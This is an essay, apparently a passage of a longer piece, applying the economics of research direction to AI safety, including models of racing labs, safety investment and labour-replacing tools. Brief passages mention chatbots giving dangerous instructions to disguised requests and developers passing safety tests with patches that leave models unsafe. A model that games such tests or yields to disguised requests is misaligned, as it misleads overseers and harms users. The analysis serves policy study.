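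A broader objection is that governments are bad at choosing which innovations to support. *Tax Subsidies* (2022), a law review article, argues that subsidising specific activities in advance faces overwhelming information problems and encourages firms to lobby for the money. Bryan and Williams note that tax credits leave the choice of projects to firms, whereas direct funding gives more say to the government, whose aims may differ from society's. They cite evidence that the US Department of Defense's research contracts with small firms are inefficient, possibly because the department tries to keep its own purchasing costs down.

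Bryan and colleagues answer that people often know which inventions would be most valuable. They did know this about a Covid-19 vaccine, although the large subsidy programmes that existed in early May 2020 still covered diagnostics and treatments in general. In most fields the most valuable invention is less obvious. Even a government that has correctly identified the best project needs to know how attractive the alternatives are, as the bonus calculation shows.

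### Later evidence

In 2022, Bryan and colleagues knew of no other empirical study of how competition distorts the direction of research. Later studies address related questions but don't test this one directly. Hill and Stein added a survey experiment to their work on protein structures. When they told researchers in several fields that a hypothetical project was very competitive, the researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This makes it more likely that competition causes researchers to rush, but the experiment did not ask them to choose between projects.

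The scientists who rushed less in the protein data worked in structural genomics groups, which the US government funds to cover a wide range of proteins. Public funding with a clear mission may therefore reduce racing without a bonus or prize, at least where the government can specify what it wants covered.

Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to later drugs with similar molecules and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful successors. Firms were more willing to develop novel drugs when they expected to keep more of the resulting knowledge for themselves, but they still developed too few of them. This fits underappropriation better than racing, and underappropriation was also the larger cause in the Covid-19 estimates.

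## What does the theory imply for AI research?

Bryan and Lemus's 2017 article presents a general theory of research, so applying it to AI safety requires inference. Bryan has also written about the direction of AI research, without mentioning that article. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue that a regulator has two conflicting jobs. It must strengthen firms' incentives to do research, because later inventors profit from it too, but weaken their incentives to work on harmful products, mediocre products that don't lead to further advances, or whatever is fashionable.

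Liability for harm is hard to set at the right level. If it is too strong, firms innovate too little, because they pay for the damage but don't collect all of the benefits. But they race to market with products they may know to be risky if it is too weak. Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve bans for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and otherwise prefer liability after the fact, largely because regulators know so little in advance. For example, the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from early 2021, was more than 100 pages long and never used the phrase "large language model".

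In a 2026 interview on the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Bryan discussed a separate question, how AI will affect science. He wants research on this, including on AI's effect on robotics and on the development of AI itself. The answer depends on where the bottlenecks are. In drug development, for example, it depends on how much a better prediction of a protein's structure helps in making a new drug. Bryan thinks measuring such bottlenecks field by field would be extremely valuable for deciding where to put resources, and that it would be worth spending $10 million to work out how to allocate $10 billion.

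Speeding up research would not by itself correct its direction. If AI made both projects ten times as fast for the three firms choosing between the vaccine and the drug, each firm would still gain slightly by switching to the drug. The social loss from developing the drug first would rise from about 1.5 to about 1.9.

### A patch or a cure

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when users disguise their requests. One remedy is a filter that catches the disguises users have already tried. Another is a new training method that removes the fault but would take much longer to develop. The two are partial substitutes, because a good filter leaves less for the training method to prevent. If the filter has the higher flow payoff, the racing distortion can apply, and with enough competitors everyone builds filters even when a planner would start with the training method.

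The distortion comes from what one firm's discovery does to its rivals' prospects, so it depends on who uses the filter. A company that sells filters to every AI developer shrinks the market for everyone working on the training method. A developer that keeps a filter for its own chatbot mostly reduces the value of its own later work, which it has every reason to take into account. The theory therefore fits sellers of safety tools, and perhaps academics racing to publish, better than it fits developers who fix their own products in private.

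The filter might also help the slower project. For instance, researchers might learn what the training has to handle by studying the attacks that get through the filter. A planner might then want the filter first as well.

The racing model leaves out a further problem. Buyers who can't tell a filter from a cure will pay about the same for both, so the maker of the cure collects a smaller share of its value. This underappropriation pushes firms toward the filter even if nobody is racing.

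### Safety and capability

Safety research and research that makes models more capable often raise each other's value. A business can do more with a capable model if it can trust the model, and a safety method prevents more harm when models can do more. The racing distortion arises only between partial substitutes, so it doesn't describe this case well. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that firms competing to sell better coding assistants may produce more controllable models, even if no customer is paying for safety.

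Underappropriation explains more here. Suppose a safety method would prevent $100 million of damage, of which $90 million would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. A capability improvement that costs the same to develop is worth $40 million to customers. Even if the developer could charge its customers the full value of both, it would earn $10 million from the safety method and $40 million from the improvement.

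The improvement may also harm outsiders. If it causes $30 million of harm, society gains only $10 million, but the developer still earns $40 million. A reward for safety work would help with the first problem but would not solve this one, which calls for making the developer pay for the harm.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, cites Bryan and Lemus's theory among those in which markets drift away from less harmful technologies. He asks what a regulator should do when people can find out which technology is harmful only by using it, and concludes that the regulator should not always support the alternative.

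Suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's value, and being harmful subtracts 15. The leading technology has advanced once and turned out to be harmful, so using it is worth 10 − 15 = −5. A second advance would raise that to 20 − 15 = 5. The alternative has not advanced yet and might also be harmful. In Gans's model, a planner would put more than half of the scientists on the technology known to be harmful if the alternative has more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful.

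This depends on the harm being moderate. If the harm exceeded 20, even a second advance could not make up for it. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as a tax on the harmful technology, and the tax at least as well as a ban on using it, but he accepts that the case for prohibition is stronger when the harm is very large. A catastrophe caused by AI would presumably be that large, and it could also cost far more than the responsible firm could pay.

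### Does competition make AI more dangerous?

Two models from late 2026 give opposite impressions. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive. But the labs are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three.

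In Gan's main scenario, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's expected payoff: 0.25 points from earning the money earlier and 2.5 from a better chance at the prize. The lab bears a third of the loss from the danger it adds, and its two rivals bear the rest. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 0.083. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, since one of them wins the prize however slowly they all go.

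| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while the common rule would stretch it to 69.

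These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

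Gan's model mainly concerns the rate of research. It resembles Loury's patent race with a shared danger added, and labs devote a fixed 5 percent of computing power to safety except where Gan imposes more. But the second row of the table bears on direction. When every lab has to devote more computing power to safety, they race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. On 29 September 2026, six companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord can lower the risk without slowing the race.

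Tsoy (2026) reaches a more encouraging result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy considers a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice, and the firms can pay for extra training to make these less frequent. They generally spend more on this training than would maximise the profits of the whole industry.

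To see why, suppose two agencies offer services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). If safety training lowers one agency's cost per booking by $1, that agency gains about $1.07 for each booking it was already selling, because it also wins new business. Its rival loses about 27 cents, so the industry gains only 80 cents. Each agency ignores its rival's loss, so it spends more on safety than the two would choose together.

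They may still spend too little. Customers gain about 60 cents from the lower cost, which brings the total benefit to $1.40, but the agency counts only $1.07 of it. With services this similar, the agencies would spend more than is best for firms and customers combined only if there were more than seven of them. Even then, more competition can reduce each agency's safety spending, because an agency with fewer sales has less to gain. The company that supplies the model may also spend too little on safety, since it cannot collect the full value of a safer model from the agencies.

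In both models, competition rewards whatever takes business from a rival, which is speed for Gan's labs and safety for Tsoy's agencies, because an agency that makes a mistake is fined or loses reputation. Both results can be true of the same company, since Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and Gan leaves out the everyday mistakes that drive customers away. Such a company might be careful about errors that embarrass it but neglect a danger that it shares with everyone else.

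There is not much evidence for either model yet. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies. We would expect a low share if developers ignored harm to outsiders, but we can't say it is too low without an estimate of the efficient share.

### Tools that replace workers, and tools that help them

The direction of AI research also matters for applications that nobody considers dangerous. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu takes a position between free-market economists and advocates of industrial policy. He assumes that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that the direction they take can be systematically wrong. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, his worry about AI is that firms will put too much effort into saving labour, because they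 don't count the social benefit of the wages they stop paying.

The planner in Bryan and Lemus's theory cares about total value, but wages also depend on how that value is divided. When a machine replaces a worker, part of the employer's gain is the worker's loss. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, therefore ask when a government should steer research toward inventions that are good for workers, and when it should leave research alone and redistribute the money afterwards.

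Suppose one AI tool replaces workers. Employers gain $16 million and workers lose $6 million, for a total gain of $10 million. Another tool helps workers do their jobs, so employers gain $5 million and workers gain $3 million, for a total of $8 million. Employers will pay more for the first tool. It can also be the better choice for society if the government can compensate workers cheaply. A $9 million transfer would leave workers with the same $3 million gain as the second tool. If each dollar that reaches a worker costs employers $1.10, employers keep $6.1 million, which is more than they would gain from the second tool. If it costs them $1.30, they keep only $4.3 million, and the second tool is the better choice.

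Korinek and Stiglitz also conclude, in more general terms, that steering is worth more when the social safety net is less efficient. In their framework, how good an invention is for workers depends on how well it complements labour, how well paid the affected workers are and how much labour goes into the goods it helps to produce. Their 2021 draft gave the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive.

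The 2026 version puts more weight on the limits of this approach. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering first becomes more useful, but past a certain point its benefits decline and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. Any steering that remains focuses more on people's well-being than on their productivity. A programme to develop AI that complements workers could therefore be worth its cost for some years but not later.

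Bryan is working on a related problem. In the interview, he described a model in which the government wants AI to be as productive as possible without reducing total wages, but cannot easily tell which capital is AI. He said the taxes that follow from this model look nothing like those people are now proposing.

### What would a policy have to know?

An advance market commitment needs a measurable target. Researchers can count infections in a vaccine trial, but a promise to pay for "a training method that makes models safe" would need a test that only a safe model could pass. Bryan, who has written test questions for one of the big labs, says he is running out of ones the models can't answer, and he expects developers to reach almost any obvious target they can train toward. He was talking about capabilities, but a safety prize would face the same difficulty, because developers could win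 it with a patch that passes the test without making the model safe.

Commitments look more practical for the ordinary mistakes in Tsoy's model, such as toxic replies or bad advice, because a buyer can count them. They look least practical for loss of control over AI, because a buyer cannot wait for failures to happen and then count them.

Directed subsidies need no final test, but labs could relabel other work to qualify for them, as firms did to get the Chinese tax cut for research. This would be hard to detect in AI because safety and capability overlap. A lab could describe its work on making a coding assistant follow instructions as safety research, and that might be partly true.

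Tsoy's model offers an argument for joint safety research. The agencies would sometimes be willing, as a group, to pay the supplier for a safer model, but they never make the extra payment because each negotiates its own fee. A consortium could collect the payment, or the government could subsidise the supplier and recover part of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit. Gan suggests a more radical kind of sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in his model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. He acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could also read the findings.

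Competition law may hinder cooperation. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. He would distinguish agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

Any of these policies also needs someone to judge what safety research is worth. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, while his own main scenario uses 75 percent. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a method that halved the risk would be worth about ten times as much at 75 percent as at 7.5 percent. The people who know most about the risk often work for the companies whose research a government would be funding or restraining. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies increasingly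 do the safety research themselves. Bryan and Teodoridis think that safety work may be easier to encourage outside the private sector, although academics have their own reasons to choose projects that journals and funders like.

The hardest thing to know is which projects researchers are passing over. Arb Research's survey covers a lot of safety research, but its compilers admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that researchers could already write a paper about. A government that funded research from such a list would tend to support what people were already doing. Bryan's proposed estimates of bottlenecks could help by showing where a missing piece was holding up everything else, even if nobody had yet proposed a project to supply it.

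Bryan and Teodoridis cite nuclear power as a case in which regulators fixed the direction of innovation too early. In the 1950s, researchers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules also came to favour those types. Light water reactors took over the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Engineers have only recently returned to some of the alternatives, such as molten salt reactors.
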